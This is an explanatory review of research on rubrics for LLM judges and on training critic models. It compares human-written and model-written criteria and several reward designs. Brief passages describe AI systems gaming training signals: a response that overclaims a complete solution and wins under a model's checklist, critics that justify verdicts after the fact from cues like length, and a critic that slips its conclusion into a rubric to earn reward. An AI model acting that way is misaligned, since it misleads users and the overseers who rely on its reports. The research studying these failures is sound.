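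Examples and context helped GPT-4o more than separate calls did. They raised its average across the 13 essay criteria from 0.552 to 0.604, with significant gains on all 13. For Llama they made little difference on average (0.603 before, 0.598 after), with significant gains on two criteria and losses on three. The researchers added the examples and context together, so it's unclear which helped GPT-4o. Neither judge gained much on the yes-or-no questions about instructions, perhaps because the examples answered different questions from those the judge had to answer.

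The best number of examples for an overall essay score also varied. The original prompts contained between 10 and 18. Cutting these to three lowered GPT-4o's agreement from 0.437 to 0.387 on the argumentative essay and from 0.695 to 0.687 on essay 4, but raised it from 0.629 to 0.644 on essay 6. Of these three tasks, only essay 6 had examples without explanations of their scores, so the explanations may account for most of the benefit of the extra examples. Llama's agreement changed significantly only on essay 6, where it also rose with fewer examples. In instruction following, adding three examples to a prompt with none raised the overall τ to 0.585 for GPT-4o and 0.578 for Llama, but neither gain was statistically significant.

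Low agreement between a judge and human experts can reflect disagreement among the experts. When all three experts gave a response the same overall score for instruction following, GPT-4o's τ was 0.792. It fell to 0.559 when only two agreed and to 0.220 when all three differed. A developer whose judge does badly on a criterion should therefore check how often people agree on it before rewriting the prompt.

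## Who writes better criteria, people or models?

In the most direct comparison so far, people wrote far better criteria than models, though the researchers chose pairs of responses that tend to mislead judges. On more ordinary pairs, a judge can become less accurate when it writes its own criteria. Unless noted otherwise, the criteria below are instance-specific and the judges' weights stay fixed.

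### The same judges with three kinds of rubric

*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,147 pairs of responses from existing test sets, covering chat, coding, science, instruction following and safety. Each request has its own checklist of 2 to 10 yes-or-no questions, usually 4 to 6. Two annotators each drafted the checklist from the request alone, and a senior reviewer merged the drafts. The checklists include requirements that the user left unstated, such as rest breaks on a walking tour for elderly people.

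Judges then compared the responses with no rubric, with a rubric they had written themselves from the request, and with the human rubric. Their preference accuracies were:

| Judge | No rubric | Own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 52.0% | 56.4% | 84.7% |
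| Gemini-3-Flash | 56.4% | 58.0% | 85.3% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9% | 59.3% | 84.2% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

Judges were 22 to 28 percentage points more accurate with human rubrics than with their own. Six of the seven judges gained only 1.6 to 6.5 points from their own rubrics. DeepSeek gained 19, but it started well below chance. Using a stronger model didn't make up for a worse rubric. GPT-4o-mini, the weakest judge, was right 73.4% of the time with human rubrics, while Gemini-3-Pro was right 60.4% of the time with its own.

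More computation didn't help either. When Zhang and colleagues increased the number of sampled rubrics from 4 to 32, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 48.0% to 46.8% and Gemini-3-Flash's stayed around 57%. Having the models revise their rubrics changed accuracy by at most one percentage point. By contrast, Gemini-3-Flash reached 75.4% with two randomly chosen questions from each human checklist, and 85.3% with eight.

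Two people also judged 100 of the pairs. They were right 92% of the time with human-written checklists and 61% of the time with checklists written by Gemini. Gemini scored 83% and 54% on the same comparison. Gemini's checklists therefore lowered people's accuracy about as much as Gemini's own, which suggests that the main problem was the criteria and not the judge's ability to apply them. But nobody judged these pairs without a checklist, so we can't tell how much of the 92% came from the human criteria and how much from people's own judgement.

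### What the models' checklists got wrong

Zhang and colleagues compared the human checklists with those from five automatic methods, which missed between 46% and 74% of the human questions. CheckEval, which missed the fewest, starts from general criteria that people wrote.

Between 54% and 76% of the model-written questions matched nothing in the human checklists. Zhang and colleagues call these hallucinations, but many were probably reasonable. Two questions matched only if essentially the same responses would pass and fail both, so a slightly broader version of a human question didn't count. Some methods also produced very long lists. If a model writes 15 questions and a person writes 5, at least 10 of the model's will usually have no match, however sensible they are. When Claude Haiku 4.5 rated how necessary each question was, it gave the lowest rating to 17.9% of the model-written questions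 and 10.1% of the human ones. Irrelevant questions were more common in the models' checklists, but missing requirements look like the bigger problem.

In one case, a user asked for Java code that would convert SQL database queries into queries for MongoDB, a different kind of database, and "handle all the cases", which no program can realistically do. The human-written checklist required a response to admit this, define which queries it supported and include code for those. The model's checklist required code that handled "all the cases", along with particular libraries and design patterns that the user hadn't mentioned. One response presented a partial converter as complete. The other explained that the task was infeasible and offered a limited version. The honest response won under the human checklist, but the false claim of completeness won under the model's, so a policy trained on such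 verdicts could learn to overclaim.

Another user asked what savings "120000 for 30 year" would produce, without giving an interest rate. The model's checklist favoured a response that assumed 3% and calculated the result, while the human checklist favoured one that asked for the rate.

In both cases, the model turned the request into a list of things to deliver without checking whether a good response could deliver them. The same mistake would explain the results on safety, where the right response is often a refusal. Gemini-3-Flash judged 25.3% of the safety pairs correctly with its own rubrics and 91.3% with human ones. But safety makes up only 7% of the benchmark, so it accounts for less than 5 points of the 27-point gap between Gemini's two overall scores.

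### Errors with a correct checklist

Judges still got between 15% and 27% of the pairs wrong with the human rubrics. Zhang and colleagues describe four kinds of error:

- **Ignoring a firm requirement.** A programmer needed a complete replacement for a function. The judge noted that one response didn't supply it, then chose that response for its better explanation.
- **Changing the weights.** A request called for a real NFL quarterback and a screenplay. One response was a screenplay about an invented player. The other named a real quarterback but placed him in college football and wasn't a screenplay. The judge counted the requirements met and chose the screenplay, which was the wrong answer according to the label.
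- **Inventing a tie-breaker.** Both responses to a question about hydration passed every check, so the judge chose the one it thought encouraged healthier habits, which wasn't on the checklist.
- **Failing to reject.** In a different pair of answers to the database request, the judge preferred code that compiled, although the part that was supposed to convert the queries consisted only of comments.

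Zhang and colleagues mostly blame the judges, but the quarterback and hydration errors seem to be at least partly the rubric's fault, because the checklists had no weights and no rule for ties. Marking the essential questions and adding a tie rule might prevent both errors. The programming error is harder to blame on the checklist, because the judge identified the failure and then disregarded it. Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) report in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* that judges often fail to update their decisions reliably when a criterion is reversed.

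### Would the gap be as large on ordinary pairs?

Probably not, because of how Zhang and colleagues selected the pairs. They kept a pair if it met at least one of three conditions:

- The request combined several requirements, which could be stated or implied.
- The worse response had a misleading advantage, such as being at least 1.5 times as long, better formatted or more confident.
- Judge models made at least two different kinds of reasoning error when they evaluated the pair.

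The first condition favours requests where an unstated requirement decides the outcome, which is where a careful human checklist should help most. The second explains how a judge could score below 50%, and the last selects pairs that judges find difficult. This selection makes the test demanding, but it also makes judges without a rubric look worse than they would in ordinary use.

The no-rubric results have another weakness. Zhang and colleagues describe this condition as a verdict without explicit reasoning, but their published prompt asks the judge to reason first. If the judges didn't reason, some of the improvement from rubrics may have come from working through the responses step by step. The comparison between human rubrics and the judges' own doesn't have this problem, since both required the judge to go through a checklist.

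A later study, *Support Vector Rubrics* (Sun, Li et al., 2026), suggests that self-written rubrics do not reliably improve accuracy. On the same benchmark, GPT-4o-mini scored 56.1% without a rubric, compared with 40.2% in the original study, and only 51.8% with its own rubrics. Across five judges, accuracy averaged 57.4% with no rubric and 57.3% with self-written ones. The advantage of human rubrics replicated much better. GPT-OSS-120B scored 83.1% with them, close to the original 84.7%.

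Sun and colleagues also tested self-written rubrics on three broader benchmarks, RewardBench, RewardBench 2 and RM-Bench. GPT-OSS-120B averaged 87.0% without a rubric and 78.5% with one it wrote itself. Accuracy fell on 10 of the 12 parts, including from 96.1% to 80.7% on easy chat. It rose from 67.5% to 70.2% on precise instruction following, where requests contain more requirements that a checklist can capture. The prompt told the judge to use only the rubric and add no other criteria, so a judge that had left something important out of its rubric couldn't take it into account.

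Neither study tested human checklists on these broader benchmarks. A judge that scores 87% can gain at most 13 points, so an improvement as large as the one on RubricBench would be impossible. Human criteria may still help on less carefully selected tasks, as they did when Yamauchi, Yano and Oyamada added them to prompts for open-ended requests.

### Learning criteria from preferences

According to *RubricHub* (2026), researchers produce rubrics automatically in three main ways: prompting a model to write them, extracting them from documents that people wrote, or inferring them from preference data. Sun and colleagues chose the last approach. They argue that a model asked for criteria tends to list general qualities of good responses, such as clarity, which often don't help separate two competing responses because both have them.

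The Support Vector Rubrics method starts with 36,591 pairs of responses from HelpSteer3, each labelled with the response people preferred. For each pair, a model proposes criteria that the preferred response satisfies better than the other. Removing duplicates and weak criteria leaves a bank of 1,024. A small neural network then uses the words in a new request to select relevant criteria, without seeing the responses.

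For each selected criterion, the judge decides whether each response passes and which is better. These verdicts become a number, d. It starts at 1 if only response A passes, −1 if only B passes and 0 otherwise, and moves by 0.25 towards whichever response the judge thinks is better. The overall verdict is

F(A, B) = Σ aᵢ × wᵢ × dᵢ

where aᵢ is the criterion's relevance to the request and wᵢ is its general importance. If F is positive, A wins. Suppose the combined weights (aᵢ × wᵢ) of two criteria are 0.6 and 0.3. Only A passes the first and is better on it, so d is 1.25. Both pass the second but B is slightly better, so d is −0.25. F is 0.75 − 0.075 = 0.675, and A wins.

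Training sets the weights by minimising the loss used for scalar reward models, with F replacing the difference in scores. After each of the first two rounds, the method finds pairs that it still gets wrong or only narrowly right. A model writes a plausible but worse alternative to each preferred response, then proposes new criteria to tell the two apart. The name comes from support vector machines, which use the cases closest to the boundary between two groups to decide where to draw it.

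On RubricBench, this raised GPT-OSS-120B's accuracy from 59.0% with its own rubrics to 82.8%, just 0.3 points below its score with human ones. Without retraining, the same bank also worked for other judges:

| Judge | Learned criteria | Own rubric | No rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 82.8% | 59.0% | 55.2% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 82.4% | 57.6% | 63.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 80.3% | 51.8% | 56.1% |
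| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 80.2% | 64.4% | 56.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 77.4% | 53.9% | 55.3% |

Accuracy depended on how the model was asked for criteria and how those criteria were weighted. It fell to 73.5% when the model had to describe what makes a response good instead of what separates two responses, and to 64.3% when the selected criteria all had equal weight.

Models wrote these criteria but relied on tens of thousands of human preferences to do so. HelpSteer3 is also one of the sources of RubricBench. Sun and colleagues removed training examples that shared a run of 13 words with any test set. This guards against copied text but doesn't remove tastes that the annotators of the training and test sets may share.

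The learned criteria also seem to succeed for a different reason from the human ones. The method reached 81.5% with only one criterion per request. Only 34 of its more than 45,000 selections were criteria specific to coding or science, although those subjects make up nearly half the benchmark. Most were either general criteria or ones associated with chat, instruction following and safety. A few of these, such as keeping to what the user asked for, may counteract the misleading features that Zhang and colleagues selected for. If so, a longer response with unrequested extras would lose for the right reason in some pairs and by luck in others. Measuring how often the shorter response is the correct choice would help test this.

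The results on the broader benchmarks fit this explanation. The learned criteria averaged 87.2% there, almost the same as GPT-OSS-120B's 87.0% without a rubric. They avoided the damage caused by self-written rubrics and raised accuracy on precise instruction following from 67.5% to 81.9%. But on RewardBench 2's safety examples, accuracy fell from 83.3% to 72.4%. Only 33 of the 1,024 criteria concern safety, and Sun and colleagues think HelpSteer3 contains too few examples of refusals.

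The learned and human criteria also led to different mistakes on RubricBench. Both led to the right verdict on 798 pairs, only the learned criteria on 152, only the human criteria on 155, and neither on 42. In one pair, a user wanted a short email saying they had no partners yet. The human checklist rewarded coverage and favoured a reply padded with other topics, while the learned criteria favoured the short one. In another, a user wanted a personal statement polished. The learned criteria favoured a tidy list of suggestions over the rewritten statement, because the bank had no criterion for whether the response had done the task.

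### Borrowing from experts' rubrics

A developer who already has some expert rubrics can show them to a model as examples. Dhole and Agichtein (2026) tried this in *RubricRAG* on HealthBench, OpenAI's set of health conversations with physician-written rubrics. Each criterion carries points, which are negative if it describes something harmful. For a new question, the method finds 20 similar questions and puts their rubrics in the prompt for Qwen3-14B, which writes a new rubric.

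Dhole and Agichtein had a judge score the same responses with the model's rubrics and the physicians', then measured how closely the two rankings agreed:

| How the model wrote the rubric | Rank correlation with scores from physicians' rubrics |
|---|---|
| No examples | 0.426 |
| Random examples | 0.466 |
| Similar examples | 0.495 |
| Similar examples, without extended reasoning | 0.545 |

Of the total gain of 0.119, turning off the model's extended reasoning contributed 0.050, adding any examples contributed 0.040, and choosing similar examples instead of random ones contributed only 0.029. Even the best result leaves a lot of disagreement with the physicians' scores. Fine-tuning the model on physicians' rubrics produced a result of 0.457, lower than using random examples did.

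Examples may help partly by showing the model how the points work. For a question from a woman in labour at a rural health post with no surgery unit, the model without examples gave −5 points to "Avoids suggesting any home management of complications without professional care". A judge that applied this criterion literally would penalise a response for doing the right thing. Five of the ten criteria had this fault. The positive criteria were worth 17 points and the negative ones −17, so a response that did everything right would score zero. With similar examples, only one of 12 criteria had the fault. Across the 300 test conversations, the average score was −0.035 with no examples, 0.397 with random ones and 0.366 with the physicians' rubrics.

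Similar examples also improved the content. The share of physicians' criteria with no close match in the model's rubric fell from 56% to 41%, and the share of the model's criteria with no close match in the physicians' fell from 56% to 42%. For the woman in labour, the new rubric covered monitoring and preparing for transport while awaiting transfer. But it was also more repetitive. One criterion rewarded advice to transfer and another penalised leaving that advice out, so a program that adds up the points would count the same advice twice.

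Before generating any rubrics, Dhole and Agichtein compared physicians' criteria at different levels of specificity. Judges were better at telling good responses from bad ones with criteria for the particular question than with more general criteria or none. This supports making criteria specific, but the test favours that result because Dhole and Agichtein created the bad responses by telling a model to follow rubrics for unrelated questions. Those responses were likely to miss what a question-specific rubric checks.

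### Clearer criteria without human labels

A cheaper approach, which needs no human labels, is to find the criteria that judges interpret differently and rewrite them. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, tested this with five judges from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. They divided general annotation guidelines and shared criteria, rather than rubrics for individual requests, into 75 smaller criteria. Claude Opus 5.5 rewrote the 23 that caused the most disagreement within their groups and, as a control, 23 others chosen at random.

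On SummEval, a set of news summaries with expert ratings, the targeted edits made the judges agree with one another more. Krippendorff's α, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, rose by 0.069 (95% interval 0.046 to 0.092). It was also 0.074 higher than with the control edits, so rewriting the disputed criteria mattered. But agreement with the experts, measured by Kendall's τ, didn't detectably change (−0.007, interval −0.037 to 0.021). On HealthBench and a set of rated conversations, neither kind of agreement improved enough to meet the standard Han and Kim had set in advance.

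The control edits gave slightly higher agreement with people than the targeted edits on all three datasets, though each difference could be due to chance. A rewrite can make every judge interpret a phrase the same way, but without human labels the editor can't know which interpretation people had in mind. For example, "a relevant summary" could mean one that covers the main points or one that leaves out minor ones. If the editor chooses the first and the experts meant the second, the judges will agree with each other more but still use the wrong interpretation.

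The editor and three of the five judges were Claude models, so the editor's wording may have been especially clear to those judges. The experiment also can't rule out a small improvement in agreement with people. Still, its results are a good reason not to measure a rubric's quality by agreement between judges.

Before the main experiment, Han and Kim found that Claude Haiku 4.5 misapplied a HealthBench criterion that is met only if the response doesn't ask the user for more information. The model correctly explained that a response consisting of questions should fail, then marked the criterion as met. Stating criteria positively might prevent such reversals, but it wouldn't clarify ambiguous criteria. Han and Kim suggest finding those through disagreement between judges, then using a small set of human labels or the original annotation instructions to decide how to rewrite them.

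## Should a critic be trained with written criteria or a plain comparison?

Training on plain comparisons can make a critic much more accurate, but there is little evidence that the improvement comes from leaving out the criteria. In two later experiments, critics improved further when training also checked their reasons. A critic rewarded only for its verdicts can give worse reasons even as its accuracy rises.

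Developers have tried four main designs:

| Design | Criteria in the prompt | What the critic learns from |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed criteria | The same few for every request | Copying a stronger model's written rationales |
| Plain comparison | None | Whether its verdict matches the label |
| Self-written criteria | None, but the critic writes a rubric before judging | Its verdict, and sometimes the quality of its rubric |
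| Supplied criteria | A different set for each comparison | Whether it reaches the verdict that those criteria imply |

### Removing the criteria and the rationales

LLaVA-Critic-R1 is the main case for a plain comparison. Wang and colleagues started with about 40,000 comparisons collected for an earlier critic, LLaVA-Critic. Each contains an image, a question, two responses, a label from a person or a GPT model, and a rationale in which GPT compares the responses on five fixed metrics. Wang and colleagues deleted the metrics and rationales so that the critic would work out its own way of comparing responses instead of copying GPT's.

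They then trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with GRPO, using this reward:

reward = 0.9 × verdict + 0.1 × format

Each term is either 0 or 1. The format term is 1 when the critic puts its reasoning and answer inside the required markers. A wrong verdict in the correct format therefore scores 0.1, and a correct verdict in that format scores 1.

For comparison, Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned the model to reproduce the rationales, with and without reinforcement learning afterwards:

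| Training | VL-RewardBench | MM-RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.7% | 71.8% |
| None, but told to think first | 52.1% | 71.8% |
| Reinforcement learning on format alone | 55.6% | 69.6% |
| Fine-tuning on 113,000 rationales | 52.5% | 72.5% |
| Fine-tuning on the 40,000 pairwise rationales | 51.9% | 72.1% |
| Fine-tuning on 113,000 rationales, then reinforcement learning | 57.9% | 77.0% |
| Reinforcement learning on verdict and format | 61.5% | 74.7% |

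Reinforcement learning on the plain comparisons raised the critic's accuracy on VL-RewardBench by 10.8 points, but nearly half of that gain didn't depend on the labels. Telling the critic to think first added 1.4 points, and rewarding it only for the format added another 3.5. The prompt may explain some of this. It tells the critic to answer "directly" while the thinking template tells it to reason first, so training on format would teach the critic which instruction to follow.

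The MM-RLHF results are much less informative. Judging by the published percentages, the test has about 170 pairs, so the gain from 71.8% to 74.7% amounts to only five pairs. The critic that had first copied rationales leads by about four pairs. On VL-RewardBench, the plain-comparison critic's lead of 3.6 points amounts to about 45 pairs.

The benefit of reinforcement learning itself seems fairly general. When Wang and colleagues applied the same training to two versions of MiMo-VL, another vision-language model, accuracy rose by 5.6 and 5.1 points on VL-RewardBench and by 7.1 and 10.6 points on MM-RLHF.

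### Three changes at once

The fine-tuned critic and LLaVA-Critic-R1 differ in three ways: whether the data included the five metrics, whether the critic had rationales to copy, and whether it learned by imitation or from rewards. Any of these could explain the nine-point gap between them on VL-RewardBench, so the table doesn't show that a critic learns better without criteria.

The critic trained by both methods provides limited evidence on this question. Its second training stage, reinforcement learning, raised its accuracy by 5.4 points on VL-RewardBench and 4.5 on MM-RLHF, so the training method matters. However, that stage used only the labels, so the results don't show what would happen if the metrics stayed in the prompt.

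Wang and colleagues do not report a reinforcement learning run that keeps the five metrics but drops the rationales. The nearest evidence is that PhyCritic lost a little accuracy when its developers retrained it without criteria, which favours keeping the criteria.

Training a critic to copy rationales can also work well. *Rationale Matters* (Qiu, Guan and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned the same 7-billion-parameter model on just 10,000 rationales and reached 69.5% on VL-RewardBench, eight points above LLaVA-Critic-R1. The rationales came from Qwen3-VL-235B, a much larger model that wrote a rubric for each comparison, and only rationales that reached the right verdict were kept. The weak result with GPT's rationales may therefore be due more to those rationales, or to the five fixed metrics, than to a general problem with imitation.

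In Wang and colleagues' experiment, imitation also made the model worse at answering questions. Its average score on seven tests of perception and general questions about images fell from 58.6 to 56.8 after it copied rationales, but rose to 60.7 after reinforcement learning on plain comparisons. This matters if one model has to both answer questions and judge the answers, as LLaVA-Critic-R1 does when it chooses among 128 of its own responses.

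### Better verdicts with worse reasons

If a critic is rewarded only for its verdict, good and bad reasoning that reach the same verdict earn the same reward. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough*, measured the effect of this on a critic that writes its own criteria. The critic marks each criterion as favouring response A, response B or neither, then gives an overall verdict. For the lease summary, one line might be "The response should state the notice period", followed by "A".

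Chen and colleagues first fine-tuned the critic on 20,000 evaluations written by Qwen3.5-397B. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on 5,000 comparisons that the fine-tuned critic had judged correctly in two to six of eight attempts. This excludes comparisons that the critic always or never judged correctly, which provide no training signal for GRPO.

They tested several versions on HelpSteer3 comparisons that came with people's written feedback. Another model, Qwen3.5-Plus, turned the feedback into reference criteria and compared the critic's criteria with them. STEP-GRM is the full method:

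| Training | Right final verdicts | Right criterion judgements | Match with people's criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 72.75% | 58.62% | 30.18% |
| Then reinforcement learning on the verdict alone | 74.93% | 54.28% | 27.43% |
| STEP-GRM without criterion checks | 75.56% | 56.45% | 32.47% |
| STEP-GRM without reference rubrics | 76.15% | 63.37% | 28.76% |
| STEP-GRM | 76.68% | 65.75% | 35.25% |

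Rewarding only the verdict raised its accuracy by 2.2 points but cut the accuracy of the criterion judgements by 4.3 points. Chen and colleagues think the critic learns to choose a winner from cues such as length or style, then labels the criteria to support its choice. STEP-GRM improved both the verdicts and the criterion judgements.

The size of the improvement is less certain, because Qwen models wrote the training evaluations, served as the critic and graded the results. STEP-GRM may partly have learned to phrase criteria in ways another Qwen model recognises, and some of the decline under verdict-only training could come from moving away from that phrasing. The human feedback limits this problem but doesn't remove it.

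### Checking one criterion at a time

STEP-GRM's main addition is a separate checker, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. To train it, Chen and colleagues split the larger model's evaluations into judgements on individual criteria. The checker receives the request, both responses and one criterion, and judges which response does better on that criterion or whether they tie. It doesn't receive the other criteria or the critic's verdict, so neither can influence its judgement. The checker stays fixed while the critic trains, which prevents the two models from changing together.

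The critic's reward is:

reward = verdict + share of criteria on which the critic and checker agree + 0.2 × format

Suppose the critic writes four criteria, rates A better on all of them and correctly chooses A overall. If the checker picks A on two criteria, B on one and a tie on the other, it agrees with the critic on half of them. The critic's reward is then 1 + 0.5 + 0.2 = 1.7. With the same verdict and full agreement, the reward would have been 2.2.

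The formula doesn't always score a correct verdict above a wrong one. A critic that gets the verdict wrong but agrees with the checker on every criterion earns 1.2, the same as one that gets the verdict right but agrees on none. This apparently did no harm here, since the final verdicts improved, but it could matter with a less accurate checker.

The other addition teaches the critic to write better criteria. During training, a program adds a reference rubric to the prompt and calculates how much more or less likely each word of the critic's original evaluation becomes. If Δ is the change in a word's log-probability, its weight is

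weight = 1 / (1 + exp(−5Δ))

A rise of 0.5 gives a weight of 0.92, and a fall of 0.5 gives 0.08. Training then reinforces words with higher weights more strongly. Once trained, the critic needs neither the reference rubric nor the checker.

The checker mostly helps the critic apply criteria, while the reference rubrics mostly help it choose them. Removing the checker's reward lowered the accuracy of criterion judgements by 9.3 points, and removing the reference rubrics lowered the match between the critic's criteria and people's by 6.5 points.

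The improvement was smaller on broader tests. With the 4-billion-parameter critic, STEP-GRM scored 85.3% on RewardBench and 74.0% on RM-Bench, which tests whether a judge detects subtle errors in well-presented responses. The version trained only on verdicts scored 83.5% and 73.2%. Training the checker seemed to matter more than making it larger. The critic's average score was 78.6% without any reward from a checker, 78.5% with an untrained 4-billion-parameter checker, 78.9% with an untrained 32-billion-parameter checker, and 79.7% with a trained 4-billion-parameter checker.

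Chen and colleagues also used STEP-GRM to train a policy, Qwen2.5-7B. The critic chose the better response in each pair, and they trained the policy on these choices with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes preferred responses more likely relative to rejected ones. The policy's average score on Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval, two tests of open-ended answers, rose from 40.3 to 48.8. Policies trained with the best alternatives, a scalar reward model and another rubric-based critic, both scored 47.1. Chen and colleagues didn't train a policy with the verdict-only critic, so we can't tell whether better criterion judgements caused the improvement.

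### Writing rubrics that another model can use

Qiu and colleagues checked self-written rubrics differently, by giving each one to a second model along with the image, the question and both responses. If the second model picked the right response, the critic earned 1 point for its rubric, and otherwise it lost 1. The critic also gained or lost 1 point for its own verdict and earned 0.5 for correct formatting.

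On VL-RewardBench, the critic scored 72.2% after reinforcement learning without the rubric reward and 75.2% with it. The gain was mostly on general questions, where accuracy rose from 61.8% to 68.5%. Accuracy on reasoning rose by less than one percentage point and stayed below the 62.8% the critic reached before any reinforcement learning.

Other tests give weaker support for the rubric reward. It added only 0.3 points on Multimodal RewardBench. On MM-RLHF, the paper's main results list the critic's accuracy as 82.94% both with and without the reward, but the detailed results list 80.59% without it. So the reward either made no difference on that test or helped the critic judge about four more pairs correctly.

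Qiu and colleagues then gave the finished rubrics to models that hadn't taken part in training. These are their scores on VL-RewardBench:

| Source of the rubric | Judge: Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Judge: Unified-Reward-SFT |
|---|---|---|
| The judge itself | 36.9% | 63.6% |
| Critic trained without the rubric reward | 52.3% | 67.8% |
| Critic trained with the rubric reward | 54.1% | 69.9% |

Unified-Reward-SFT, an existing reward model, scored 66.1% without a generated rubric and lower when it wrote its own. Self-written rubrics also made text judges less accurate in the broader benchmarks described earlier. The trained critics' rubrics helped both judges, but critics trained without the rubric reward achieved most of the improvement. Fine-tuning on the larger model's rubrics, followed by ordinary reinforcement learning, was apparently enough to teach the critic to write fairly useful rubrics.

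The critic can also earn the rubric reward without writing good general criteria. It sees both responses before it writes the rubric, so it can put its conclusion in a criterion. If two responses give different colours for a tissue box, the critic could write "The response should say that the box is green". Another model will then choose the green answer even if it can't see the colour well.

Such a criterion is useful when the critic is right, much as a reference answer would be, but otherwise the rubric passes on the critic's mistake. Chen and colleagues tell their critic not to mention response A or B in a criterion, but that rule would still allow this one. Writing the rubric from the request alone, as people did for RubricBench, avoids the problem.

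### Learning from human critiques

A critic can also learn from criteria that never appear in its prompt. *EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lets the critic compare responses in its own words. During training, one helper model lists the key points that a good comparison should cover, and another marks each point as matched, missing or incorrect. The helpers first learn from 12,000 HelpSteer3 comparisons with human critiques, and training then extends to 48,000 comparisons that have only a preference label.

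The score for a critique is

score = 2m / (2m + u + 2e)

where m is the number of key points matched, u the number missing and e the number incorrect. A critique that matches three points, misses one and gets one wrong scores 6/9, or 0.67. If it had left out the incorrect point, it would score 6/8, or 0.75, so a false statement costs more than an omission.

Unlike STEP-GRM, EnGRICH gives credit for a good critique only if the verdict is right, so a critic can't make up for a wrong verdict with plausible reasons. However, Qiu and colleagues tried several rewards that tied rubric credit to the verdict, including some that gave none after a wrong verdict, and all of them worked less well than adding the two rewards. The best way to combine the rewards may depend on how reliable the checker is.

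EnGRICH also tries to learn from comparisons that the critic gets wrong in every attempt. The critic sees which key points one of its failed critiques missed or misstated, but not the correct verdict, and tries again. If the new verdict is right, the new attempt replaces the failed one in training.

Averaged over seven benchmarks, the results were:

| Training | Qwen3-4B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|
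| None | 62.9% | 63.1% |
| Copying human critiques | 61.4% | 65.2% |
| Reinforcement learning on verdict and format | 65.9% | 67.4% |
| EnGRICH | 69.2% | 70.3% |

EnGRICH beat the verdict-only critic on every benchmark with both models. As with STEP-GRM, the reasons given for the verdicts improved too. When Li and colleagues removed the key-point score from the reward, the share of correct verdicts whose critiques GPT-5.5 judged unreliable rose from 17.1% to 25.8%.

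But human critiques didn't always help. When the helper that lists key points stopped learning after its initial training, Gemma's average fell to 66.7%, slightly below the verdict-only result. In the full method, the helper keeps learning on all 60,000 comparisons and is rewarded when its key points rank critiques with right verdicts above those with wrong ones. Without this further training, key points learned from HelpSteer3 may fit mathematics, safety or creative writing poorly. A developer who trains a critic on human criteria from one area should therefore be careful about applying them unchanged to another.

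Li and colleagues' policy experiment includes the control that Chen and colleagues left out. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct for 100 steps with different critics supplying the reward:

| Critic used as the reward | IFEval | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (initial policy) | 84.8 | 39.6 | 15.2 |
| Trained on verdict and format | 83.7 | 40.5 | 19.2 |
| EnGRICH | 87.1 | 42.8 | 21.4 |

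IFEval tests instructions that a program can check, such as word limits. The improvement on IFEval is useful evidence because it doesn't depend on another judge having the same preferences as the critic. This was a short training run with one policy, so the advantage may not hold over longer training, but the result suggests that supervising a critic's reasons can help the policy.

Li and colleagues say that training for two earlier critics, DeepSeek-GRM and RM-R1, relied largely on whether the final verdict was right. Comparing finished models provides little evidence about whether that was a mistake. In Chen and colleagues' comparison, RM-R1 averaged 77.7% on RewardBench and RM-Bench with 7 billion parameters, J1 averaged 79.6% with 8 billion, and STEP-GRM averaged 79.7% with 4 billion and 81.5% with 8 billion. The critics started from different models and used different training data,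 and either difference could explain gaps of this size.

### Training a critic to follow any criteria

A developer may want to change the criteria after training, for example when a company adopts a new refusal policy. To allow this, the critic needs training in following criteria that someone else supplies. The clearest success so far is the Qwen3-4B judge that Jia and colleagues trained, which was about equally accurate whether the criteria supported or opposed the user's choice.

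Without such reversals, a critic can do well in training without reading the rubric. Qiu and colleagues' second model illustrates the risk. They first fine-tuned it on 5,000 examples of applying a supplied rubric, then trained another version with rewards for reaching the right verdict. Critics trained with feedback from the rewarded version scored lower on VL-RewardBench (73.4%) than critics trained with feedback from the version that was only fine-tuned (75.2%).

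Qiu and colleagues attribute this to the inconsistent reasoning that verdict-only rewards can produce. Another possibility is that the second model learned to find the better response regardless of the rubric. It would then approve bad rubrics as well as good ones, and the critic would learn little from its feedback.

If the second model is too weak, reinforcement learning can make the critic less accurate. With an untrained 3-billion-parameter model checking the rubrics, the critic's accuracy on MM-RLHF fell from 79.4% to 76.5%. Using several models didn't help either. The best combination reached only 62.7% on VL-RewardBench, possibly because the models' feedback conflicted.

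STEP-GRM's checker has a narrower task because it judges one criterion at a time. The same two responses can appear with different criteria that favour different responses, so the checker has to use each criterion to answer correctly. A similar approach should work for whole rubrics if the training data includes enough cases where changing the criteria changes the winner.

### Do the training and test prompts match?

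A test can understate a critic's ability if its prompt differs from the critic's training prompt. Researchers generally keep the two consistent for their own critics. LLaVA-Critic-R1 uses the same thinking template in training and testing, and Chen and colleagues turned off Qwen3's thinking mode at test time to match the training output format.

The comparison may be unfair to the critics trained to copy GPT's rationales. Wang and colleagues say they used the thinking template for all models in their main evaluation. If that includes these critics, they were tested in a different format from the one they had learned. This mismatch could explain part of their nine-point deficit on VL-RewardBench. It would also help explain why reinforcement learning improved them so much, since that stage would have taught them the test format.

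The set-up can have a large effect on a model's score. Untrained Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 50.7% on VL-RewardBench without a rubric in Wang and colleagues' experiment, but 36.9% with a rubric it had written itself in Qiu and colleagues' experiment. On MM-RLHF, the scores were 71.8% and 40.0%. Some of the difference may come from verdicts that a program couldn't read. Because the starting scores differ so much, comparing LLaVA-Critic-R1's 61.5% with the 75.2% of Qiu and colleagues' critic doesn't show which design is better.

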